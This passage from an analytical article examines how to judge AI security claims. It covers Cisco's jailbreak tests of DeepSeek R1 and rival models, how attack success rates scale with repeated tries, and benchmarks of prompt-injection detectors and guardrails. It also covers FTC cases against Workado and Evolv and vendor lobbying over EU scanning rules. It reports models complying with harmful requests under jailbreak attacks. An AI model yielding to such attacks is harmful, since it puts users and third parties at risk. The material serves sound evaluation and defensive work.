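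MIT Sloan also rewrote its article about the research. An editor's note on the new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, says that references to the paper have been removed. In May 2026 the note still said the paper was being updated.

Siegel defended the work, telling reporters that its main points were that criminals' use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper, which had already given that measurement to two decimal places.

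He may well be right that the use of AI is growing. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, describes extortionists who use AI to gain leverage over victims during negotiations, with a group called FulcrumSec as the leading example. The 80% figure is a bad statistic, but that isn't evidence that the danger is small. A company that had bought protection because of that figure would have to start again by asking how AI changes the attacks it is likely to face.

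### What the DeepSeek tests compared

The ransomware figure was unreliable because of how it was counted. A test that security vendors ran on a Chinese AI model in early 2025 is much more reliable, but it supports weaker conclusions than the headlines suggested.

On 31 January 2025, the network and security company Cisco published a test of R1, a model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just released. R1 rivalled the best American models and had reportedly cost far less to train. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran the test, and the Cisco team came from Robust Intelligence, a testing start-up that Cisco had bought the year before. Fortune (2025) wrote that R1 "failed every single test".

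Cisco tested R1 on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests that researchers use to see what a model will agree to do. A program tried to jailbreak R1 on each request, and people helped verify the results. The attack success rate was the share of requests for which the program found at least one jailbreak that worked, and for R1 it was 100%.

Fifty requests is a small sample, but it is large enough for this purpose. If R1 had resisted more than about 6% of such requests, the chance of 50 failures out of 50 would have been less than one in twenty. The finding that R1 was easy to jailbreak is therefore solid for the kinds of requests in HarmBench. It is weaker evidence of how much harm R1 could do, because a model can agree to a harmful request and still give a useless answer.

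The comparison models were Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to SecurityWeek. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives an attack success rate of 26% for o1 and 36% for Claude. Futurism reported 96% for Llama. Out of 50 requests, that is 13 successful jailbreaks for o1, 18 for Claude and 48 for Llama, compared with 50 for R1.

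R1 resisted none of the requests, Llama resisted two, and o1 resisted 37. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too wide to be chance, but a different random sample could easily have closed the gap between R1 and Llama. Yet Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". The sentence is true, but it uses "partial resistance" to describe both Llama's result and o1's. Anyone who read only the headline would have concluded that the Chinese model was uniquely unsafe, when a well-known American model had done about as badly.

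Llama's result also weakens the Cisco researchers' suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Meta had plenty of money, and its model failed nearly as often. The test measured how finished models behaved, so it could not show how training had changed them. A simpler explanation is that some developers put less work into making their models refuse, whatever they spend on the rest.

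Cisco's report also recommends a remedy, ending its summary with the importance of "enterprises using third-party guardrails". The report describes its test method as similar to the one in AI Defense, a Cisco product. But the researchers did not test R1 behind a guardrail, so the results can't show that one would have helped. A company worried by R1's 100% attack success rate could have bought a guardrail, the only option that would earn Cisco money, or it could have chosen o1 or kept R1 away from tasks where a jailbreak would matter.

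Enkrypt AI, a start-up that sold red-teaming and guardrails, published its own report on R1 at about the same time. It gave its main results as multiples, or how many times as often R1 produced a given kind of harmful output as a rival did. Multiples leave out the underlying rates. "Four times as often" could mean 80% against 20%, or 0.4% against 0.1%, and a buyer would respond to those quite differently. Enkrypt AI also chose the rivals, and the multiple depends on that choice. In Cisco's test, R1's attack success rate was nearly four times o1's but 1.04 times Llama's.

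Futurism mentions another security company, Adversa AI, that found R1 easy to jailbreak. Agreement among vendors is some evidence, since each ran its own tests. But they all had the same reason to publish alarming results and withhold dull ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with nothing to sell.

Later tests came from organisations that do not sell guardrails. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found them much easier to jailbreak than the American models it used for comparison. But CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The comparison models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and did not include Llama, the American model that had done so badly in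 Cisco's test.

A government's interest of this kind is easier to overlook than a vendor's because the government isn't selling anything. The remedy in both cases is to separate the measurement from the conclusion. CAISI's evidence that DeepSeek's models were easy to compromise is credible and agrees with other evaluators' findings. Concluding that foreign models are less safe than American ones would require testing a wider range of foreign and American models.

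FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has since tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* reports success rates of 98% to 100% in every area, even for attackers with little skill. A jailbreak already published for the previous model still worked unchanged. These results suggest that Cisco was right about DeepSeek's weak safeguards, and that the safeguards stayed weak long after the vendors had pointed out the problem, although FAR.AI tested a different model and used different requests from Cisco's.

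### One try or a hundred

An attack success rate can refer to single attempts or to whole test cases in which the attacker may try many times. The two rates can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer has a 1% chance of success, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. Each attempt then has a 99% chance of failing, so the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

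The same calculation for other numbers of tries shows how quickly the risk grows.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attack on a model has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that the model resists 99% of attacks, and a vendor could truthfully announce that attackers break it 63% of the time. A reader who sees only one of these figures should ask how many attempts it allows, and expect the developer to prefer the figure that makes the danger look small and the vendor the one that makes it look large.

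Cisco counted whole test cases and did not publish the number of tries for each. If the program had 100 tries at every request, a model that refused nine times out of ten would almost certainly still have scored 100%. R1 may have refused far less often than that, but the published figure can't show whether it did. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the figures themselves, provided the program made the same effort against each.

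Real attempts are seldom independent, so the calculated success rate can be too high or too low. If a model always complies with one harmful request in a hundred and always refuses the other 99, its average success rate per attempt is 1%, but an attacker who tries every request 100 times still gets only that one answer. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the table predicts. Repeating a prompt word for word may achieve nothing. Cisco tested its models at the least random setting, at which a model tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. The 63% is best treated as an illustration of how far apart two honest figures can be, and a tester has to run the repeated attempts to find the real figure.

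The figure a buyer needs depends on who might attack and what would stop them. A bank that locks an account after three suspicious messages should care mostly about the rate over a few tries, though an attacker can open more accounts. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can keep trying for as long as they like. If a harm needs to happen only once to be serious, such as the leak of a customer database, the rate over many tries is the better guide. For a nuisance such as an occasional rude reply, the rate per try is probably enough.

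### When the developer raises the alarm

AI developers are sellers too, and their warnings deserve the same scrutiny. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before comparable models became widely available.

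Critics called the announcement marketing, and they had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic had built the model, run the first tests and chosen which results to publish. Calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is unusually capable, which customers and investors want to hear. Restricting the model's release made the warning look serious, but it also kept most outsiders from checking it. Most readers could not have completed the third or fifth step of the procedure.

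Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that sells no models, did have access to Mythos Preview. It ran its own tests and found the model clearly stronger at cyberattack tasks than the models it had tested before. In some attempts, the model completed a long simulated attack on a company's network from beginning to end, which no earlier model had done in AISI's tests. AISI pointed out that the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result did not show how the model would fare against a well-protected company.

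Anthropic was right on the main point, that the model was a real advance in the ability to attack computer systems. A reader who dismissed the claim because Anthropic stood to gain from it would have been wrong. AISI also has interests, since it relies on developers for early access and exists because governments worry about AI. But it chose its own tests and published their limits along with the result, which is more than the ransomware paper offered.

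The outside tests supported the claim about capability more firmly than the decision to restrict access. The risk that a general release would have led to a wave of break-ins depends on how many criminals would have used the model, how well Anthropic's safeguards would have held and how quickly software companies would have repaired the flaws, so a test of the model alone can't determine it. Somebody who accepted AISI's findings could still have thought the restriction excessive, or suspected that Anthropic welcomed the publicity.

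A company that had to act before AISI gave its independent opinion could still have compared the harm from wrongly believing Anthropic with the harm from wrongly doubting it. Installing security updates faster is useful even if the warning turns out to be exaggerated, so an unconfirmed claim was reason enough to do it. The same claim did not justify signing a three-year contract for a new defensive product.

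## Checking a vendor's claim that its product works

A company convinced that a danger is real still has to find out whether the product reduces it. Vendors often advertise a guardrail with a percentage, such as 98% accuracy or 99% of attacks blocked. Even an honest test result may be a poor guide to how the guardrail will perform after installation, because the result depends on what the vendor counted and the text it used for the test.

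### How 99% becomes less than 1%

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a guardrail flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. It depends on both the guardrail and the base rate, which is the share of all prompts that are harmful.

Suppose a vendor tests a guardrail on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The guardrail flags 4,750 of the 5,000 harmful prompts (a recall of 95%) and 50 of the 5,000 harmless ones (a false positive rate of 1%). Of its 4,800 flags, 4,750 are right, so its precision is about 99%.

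A customer then installs the guardrail on a service where 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful. It performs as well as it did in the test, catching 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. In a million prompts, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags are correct, a precision of 0.94%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI models, gives the general formula. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

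precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For the guardrail in the example, the formula gives these results.

| Harmful prompts in the traffic | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a guardrail classifies correctly, is even less informative when harm is rare. This guardrail would be 99% accurate on the million prompts, while one that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

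A guardrail with low precision can still be useful. If each flag only triggers a slower and more careful check, the guardrail works well, because it cuts a million prompts to about 10,000 and misses only five harmful ones. If a person has to read every flag, they will read about 106 for each real case and will probably stop paying attention. If the guardrail blocks every prompt it flags, one harmless request in 100 goes unanswered. For half of the flags to be right at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

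### Choices that flatter a product

Most guardrails give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The vendor chooses the threshold, the test data and the competing products to compare against, and each choice can improve the test result without improving the product.

| Choice | Why it flatters the product | How it shows in a report |
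|---|---|---|
| The vendor builds the benchmark | It can leave out attacks that the product misses | The benchmark is the vendor's own, and outsiders can't get the prompts |
| The test data resemble the training data | The product has practised on the test | One dataset supplies both halves, or the report doesn't name the training data |
| The vendor sets the threshold after seeing the results | No customer could have picked it in advance | Words such as "best" or "optimal", or a different threshold for each test |
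| The rivals are weak | Almost anything looks good beside them | Old versions, or rivals that nobody tuned on the data the product learned from |
| There is no figure for harmless traffic | Blocking everything gives perfect recall | "Attacks blocked" with no false positive rate |

These choices are not always signs of bad faith. *GuardNet* (2026), which proposes a new detector for prompt injection and jailbreaks, ranks the competing models by the best score each reaches across many thresholds tried on the test set. This treats the models alike, but a customer is unlikely to match any of those scores.

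Comparisons with rival products need particular care. Protect AI, the vendor that Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025, released a free injection detector called ProtectAI v2 in 2024. *GuardNet* and at least two other 2026 papers compare their authors' own detectors with it. One of these, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), states that its own models were trained on data from the same source as part of the test, while ProtectAI v2 was not. A vendor could leave that disclosure out of a sales brochure presenting the same comparison.

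In *GuardNet*, ProtectAI v2 scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 examples that were new to it. The paper concludes that the detector had memorised its training data. That may be true, but the 200 examples came from a benchmark of plainly harmful and harmless requests, and a detector built to find injected instructions has no particular reason to flag a plainly harmful request. Testing a rival product on a task it was not built for can make it look weak.

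The last row of the table is the easiest to check. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared three injection scanners and found that Protect AI's LLM Guard caught every attack but had the highest false positive rate. Vigil raised no false alarms, though it caught fewer attacks. A buyer who saw only the recall figures would have ranked Vigil too low.

### Evaluators that sell training data to the firms they rank

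A benchmark from outside the vendor avoids some of these problems if the outsider has no stake in the result. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) drew attention to companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models. Their main example was Scale AI, which had started its own leaderboards with secret test questions. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but outsiders then can't check them. A company that ranks its own customers' models has a financial reason to write questions that suit those customers.

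Bansal and Maini argued that the ranking could be skewed even if the company behaved honestly, because the people who write its training data may also judge the results. They simulated this by using two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two companies' staff. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged both copies' replies to 805 new queries.

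As a judge, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that same copy 39% of the time. Claude may have preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers because it was better, so the evidence of bias is the 12-point difference between the judges. The experiment used AI models in place of people and covered only one pair of models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real company. But it does show that a ranking can favour a customer even if nobody leaks a question. Bansal and Maini wanted evaluators that rank their own customers to publish their financial ties, which would also help where a developer has paid for a benchmark without disclosing it.

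### What independent tests found

Sander Schulhoff writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that some vendors promise their guardrails catch 99% of attacks. Independent tests in 2025 and 2026 found that such a figure can be true for one set of attacks and badly wrong for another.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 publicly downloadable injection detectors, some of which require accepting a licence. The detectors had to find malicious instructions in three benchmarks. BIPIA hides them in e-mails, tables and answers about code. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate an agent's work, so the detector sees what the agent's tools return, such as calendar entries or order records. For each benchmark, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text. The table gives the recall of seven detectors at these thresholds, and the share of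 harmless AgentDojo tasks that each would have interrupted at its normal threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
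| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo because its published training data include 1,116 BIPIA texts. Although Liu used attacks that were not in that data, PIGuard had been trained on others from the same source in the same kinds of document. Mozilla.ai was an outside tester, but its 2025 comparison had also relied on BIPIA, and it concluded that PIGuard was effective.

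Liu also found that training on an attack's wording did not help much. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts and not inside an agent's records. It caught 52.1% of the texts containing those attacks and 55.8% of the texts containing the others. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no trace of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that he searched, but its developers had trained it on text of the same form as the benchmarks. A product trained on data similar to a benchmark's can therefore get a misleading score, though buyers do want a product trained on data that resemble their own traffic.

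False alarms followed a more regular pattern. At their normal thresholds, the detectors flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of the harmless tool outputs, and those with many false alarms on one agent benchmark mostly had many on the other. False alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict the rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. PIGuard classified a message reading "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence.

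False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because one task involves many outputs, and a single flag can stop the whole task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of outputs and its errors are independent, a task with 20 outputs has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of at least one false alarm.

Liu's benchmarks simulate attackers who do not adjust to the detector, so recall against a determined attacker would probably be lower. The test also left out paid services. *BELLS-O* (2026) covers some of these, including Lakera Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, alongside general-purpose models that can do the same job. A vendor in that comparison should be able to explain its results.

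Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten free guardrails from companies such as Meta, Google and IBM. The top scorer, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest gap between the two scores, at 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that the guardrails had been trained on the public prompts, which probably explains part of the difference. But the new prompts were also harder, because Young wrote many of them to disguise harmful requests as business or research. In addition, 135 of the 145 were harmful, whereas the public set also contained harmless prompts that a lenient guardrail would classify correctly.

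A guardrail can even look too strict on one test and too lenient on another. The Llama Guard models in Young's study were far too lenient, passing almost all harmless prompts but catching at most 22% of harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrails and found that the older Llama Guard 2 was far too strict, with many more false alarms than misses. The versions differ, so both results may be right, but a buyer told only that "Llama Guard" is strict, or lenient, would learn very little.

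*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests a classifier in a way that a buyer could ask a vendor to copy. The researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on 16 of their 17 datasets and tested it on the one left out. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so in an ordinary test, which mixes all the datasets and splits them at random, a classifier could do well just by recognising where a text came from. Leaving out a whole dataset removes that shortcut, and the paper reports that scores fell as a result.

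### Workado and Evolv

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against two companies over claims of this kind. Both sold detectors rather than guardrails, but the same measures apply.

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and said the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that Workado neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts and put it online for free. They had published these details along with their test results. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic writing. On a mix of non-academic human and AI text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and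 the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

When the FTC announced the case, it said that accuracy on general text was "just 53 percent" and that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the FTC confused accuracy with recall, the share of AI-written texts that the tool detected, which was 53.2%. A coin toss would also have wrongly flagged half of the human-written texts. If the two published figures came from the same test and half of its texts were human-written, the tool wrongly flagged only about 4% of those, though Workado's claim was still far from the truth.

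The FTC's consent order with Workado became final in August 2025. It forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and notify customers. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that Workado must describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, and that most of the order lasts 20 years. Each violation can cost Workado up to $53,088.

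Evolv sells scanners that use AI to find weapons on people as they walk through, and over 800 American schools had them. The FTC alleged that Evolv had promised to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Presumably, Evolv could have set the sensitivity to keep either promise, but not both.

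Evolv had also cited a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), which it called a "fully independent third party". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the complaint's allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* describes two versions of the report. The public version gave Evolv a score of 2.84 out of 3, while the private version recorded that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. An Evolv employee had used tracked changes to delete the statement that "knives were not consistently detected".

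NCS4 replied that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback and had not let Evolv edit the report directly. Evolv did not dispute the private findings, but argued that publishing them would help people smuggle weapons past its scanners. That is a fair reason to keep some details secret, but it doesn't justify a public score that leaves out the main weakness. NCS4 itself had recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

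A later trial in New York's subway shows how most of such a machine's alarms can be false when few people carry weapons. CBS News reported that police carried out 2,749 scans, which found 12 knives and no guns and gave 118 false positives. If those were all the alarms, only about 9% were correct, even though the scanner wrongly flagged only about 4% of the people without weapons. The figures can't show how many weapons it missed.

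A court approved the settlement with Evolv in December 2024. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without competent and reliable evidence, which it defines as objective work by qualified people using methods that their profession accepts. Certain schools could cancel their contracts, unless they had first run a trial of at least 30 days. The order did not require Evolv to refund past payments.

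Evolv said that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only its past marketing. The order leaves Evolv free to sell the scanners, but the complaint also alleged that they failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, which seems to bear fairly directly on their efficacy.

### Schulhoff's case against selling the test with the filter

Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a competition in which people try to break AI systems, argues that automated red-teaming and guardrails help sell each other. He describes a typical sale in an account he admits is "somewhat speculative". A head of security hears that prompt injection is a serious problem and calls a vendor. The vendor's red-teaming software gets the customer's chatbot to say terrible things. This alarms the customer, and the vendor offers a guardrail that it says will stop almost all such attacks.

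Schulhoff objects to the first half of the sale, the red-teaming software, because no current language model resists every attack. The software always finds something, so the customer learns nothing about their own system from the result. He objects to the second half, the guardrail, because vendors usually test guardrails on a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to fool other models. Attackers who adapt to the defence they face have defeated many published defences. Schulhoff suggests that a vendor's red-teaming software would break the same vendor's guardrail.

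His own remedy is to limit what an AI system can reach, as the design change does in the bank example. He does not object to products for monitoring and compliance.

The first objection goes a little too far. Finding one successful attack proves little, but success rates can differ widely between systems, as they did between R1 and o1 in Cisco's test, so a red-teaming report that compares them is useful. Schulhoff also has something to sell, since he offers courses, a certificate and private red-teaming, and his essay recommends finding an expert or retraining staff. But his point about fixed test prompts agrees with what Liu and Young found.

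Defenders of guardrails reply that an imperfect filter still makes attacks harder. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made this argument in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's new safety tools*, about two classifiers that OpenAI had released for free. He accepted that determined attackers would get through, but thought the classifiers were useful against "the less-determined folks". If a filter misses one attempt in 20, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to succeed, which matters if each one costs money or risks the loss of an account.

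Schulhoff answers that guardrails did not put people off in his live challenges, even when they took a bit longer to beat. But people who enter a contest to break guardrails are not typical of everyone who might misuse a chatbot, so this is weak evidence about casual offenders. His view is stronger where attackers lose nothing by trying. David Krueger, an AI safety professor, told Nolan that publishing a classifier also helps attackers, who can then practise on their own copy before trying the real system.

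Making attacks harder also burdens other users. A service that suspends accounts after three flags would stop most casual attackers, but with a false positive rate of 1%, it would also suspend a typical innocent user after about 300 prompts. The case for a partial defence therefore depends on the false positive rate as much as on recall, and is strongest when the guardrail supplements limits on access rather than replacing them.

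### What a buyer should have before signing

The most useful evidence is a trial on the buyer's own traffic, in which the guardrail records what it would flag but blocks nothing. Staff can then estimate precision by reading a random sample of the flagged prompts. Harmful prompts that the guardrail missed are much harder to find by sampling. In the example of a million prompts, only five of the 989,906 it did not flag were harmful, so a sample small enough to read would very likely include none of them.

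To measure recall, the buyer has to plant attacks. Someone with no ties to the vendor should write them in the form they would take in real use, and the vendor should not see them beforehand. With 300 planted attacks, a measured recall of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

Claims about false alarms are especially hard to verify with small tests. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless texts could still have a false positive rate of 1%. Horizon-Labs raised none on 339 AgentDojo outputs but wrongly flagged 0.7% of τ-bench outputs.

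The vendor should also supply the following in writing:

- the counts behind every percentage, separately for harmful and harmless text, with a threshold that it fixed before the test;
- the sources of the training data, or at least a signed statement that neither the benchmark nor data made in the same way was among them;
- results for each type of attack, since almost every detector in Liu's study missed most injections that asked for some unrelated but harmless task;
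- the result of running its own red-teaming software against its own guardrail, with the number of attempts;
- the full report of any test it calls independent, including unpublished versions, and the names of those who designed, paid for and edited it;
- a right to cancel, and to recover some of the price, if the product does worse in use than in the trial.

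## When vendors help write the rules that require their products

When the law requires companies to buy a product, they can't turn it down, so the vendor has much less reason to show that it works. Such a requirement is very valuable to the vendor. But legislators still need to hear from vendors, who know more than almost anyone else about what their products can do.

### Thorn and the EU's scanning proposal

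Thorn is an American non-profit that the actors Ashton Kutcher and Demi Moore founded in 2012 to protect children from sexual abuse online. It sells Safer, software that finds abuse images by matching their digital fingerprints to those of images that investigators have already identified. Safer also uses machine learning to recognise abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would have let authorities order online services, including encrypted messengers, to scan for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for grooming (adults approaching children online for sex). Critics call it "Chat Control". A service that received such an order would have needed scanning software, and few services could have written their own.

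In September 2023 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network published an investigation into who stood to gain from the proposal. The campaign group European Digital Rights publicised the investigation in *Who benefits from the EU Commission's mass surveillance law?* A committee of the European Parliament then asked Parliament's researchers to map who had helped prepare the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Commission proposal on preventing and combating child sexual abuse* (2023) lists seven meetings between Thorn and Commissioners or their staff, five of them before the proposal came out. The first was a video conference with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in November 2020.

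Seven meetings was not unusual. Google also had seven and Meta had ten, and both would have had to do the scanning. EDRi had two, both in the spring of 2020 and neither specifically about this proposal. The list covers only senior officials and their staff, so it leaves out contact with the people who did the drafting. The research service concluded that the Commission had consulted widely and followed its transparency rules, although the Commission gave the public nine weeks to respond instead of the required twelve.

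Thorn's influence is easier to see in the figures. The Commission's impact assessment, which set out the evidence for the proposal, said that Thorn's classifier for new images could reach a precision of 99.9% while finding 80% of the abuse images in a test collection. Both figures came from Thorn. A later study for Parliament repeated them but described the 99.9% as the tool's "sensitivity and specificity". That can't be right, because sensitivity is the share of abuse images the tool finds, which Thorn had put at 80%.

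The mix-up matters because a specificity of 99.9% means only that the false positive rate is 0.1%, and most of the tool's flags could still be wrong where abuse images are rare. The study added that independent experts would struggle to check Thorn's figures because of the fingerprinting method used in the test. For grooming, the Commission cited an accuracy of 88%, a figure from Microsoft, which had led the development of the detection tool and licensed it to other companies through Thorn. Legislators therefore had figures for the proposal's two hardest tasks only from organisations that made or distributed the tools.

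A journalist asked to see the Commission's exchanges with Thorn from the drafting period, and the Commission withheld four documents, arguing that it was protecting Thorn's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) found maladministration. Euronews (2024) quoted the Ombudsman's view that Thorn's input had "significantly informed the Commission's decision-making". This is compatible with the research service's favourable verdict on transparency, because the public could find out that Thorn and the Commission had met, but not everything they had told each other.

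### A job offer at Europol

Two officials of Europol, the EU's police agency, also moved to Thorn. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the EU Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation (Europol) dealt …* (2025) accepted the agency's handling of one, who joined Thorn's board in 2023 under conditions Europol had set, but found maladministration in the other case.

That official told Europol about the job about two months before starting it at the end of 2021. He worked on matters directly related to Thorn's interests and, according to public information, led the team that specialised in them. Europol kept him in the same role until he left. An internal committee recommended attaching conditions to the move, but because of a human error the decision-makers apparently never considered the recommendation. They approved the move without conditions and left no record of assessing the risk. Patrick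 Breyer, the former member of the European Parliament who brought the complaint, says the official had worked at Europol on an AI pilot project for detecting abuse images and later registered as a lobbyist for Thorn at the German parliament.

Europol replied that nothing indicated an actual conflict and that keeping the official in post was an acceptable risk given the benefit to victims. It said it had never bought anything from Thorn. It also argued that the staff rules required him to report a conflict first, and neither he nor his manager had seen one. The Ombudsman answered that someone who hopes to join an organisation already shares its interests to some extent. She did not find that he had favoured Thorn. Europol could have ended the conflict by giving him other work, and it has since promised a new procedure that could include such transfers.

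### The case for Thorn, and where the law stands

Slifer (2023), Thorn's policy director in Brussels, called the allegations unfounded in a letter to the parliamentary committee and wrote that Thorn's only objective was to make the online world safe for children. Agence Europe's *Withdrawal of child pornography content online* reports that Ylva Johansson, the Commissioner responsible for the proposal, denied having wanted to favour technology companies.

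Thorn's non-profit status is only a partial answer, since a non-profit also has salaries to pay and may depend on its sales. Its 2021 submission to the Commission is better evidence in its favour. According to the research service's summary, Thorn asked for legal certainty for companies that voluntarily look for abuse material, and the recommendations listed do not include compulsory scanning.

Child-protection groups that don't sell scanners wanted much the same. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, by the anoni.net community (2026), cites a coalition of children's rights advocates that called for a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection, including of grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, described matching known images as effective and protective of privacy. During the 18 weeks from December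 2020 when a change in EU law left voluntary scanning without a clear legal basis, the number of files in EU-related reports to the American centre that collects them fell by 58%, though the abuse itself presumably didn't fall with it.

Compulsory scanning on the scale of the 2022 proposal has not become law. An interim regulation, valid until 3 April 2028, lets services voluntarily scan messages, except those with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the French app Yubo do so. Yubo had told the Commission that it used Thorn's tools.

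Negotiators are due to settle the permanent rules on 8 December 2026 but had not agreed on the main points by 2 December. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, want to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine governments want it to cover new images and grooming as well as known images. Parliament instead wants compulsory searches, limited to known images and specific suspects and approved by a judge. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports talk of bypassing Parliament's negotiators. Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed removing the voluntary scheme's explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow scanning on a user's device before a message is encrypted.

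The dispute over detecting new images and grooming is therefore still open, and the accuracy figures for those tasks came from Thorn and Microsoft. Matching known images is much simpler, and a law limited to it would depend far less on classifiers.

### Certified verifiers in advertising

Sometimes an industry creates the requirement itself. Advertisers pay DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) to keep their ads off objectionable pages and away from bots, programs that load web pages with nobody watching. Two industry bodies vouch for such firms. The Media Rating Council accredits measurement services after an audit, and the Trustworthy Accountability Group awards seals to members that meet its guidelines. Large advertisers often look for these credentials, so the people who write the criteria help decide which products sell.

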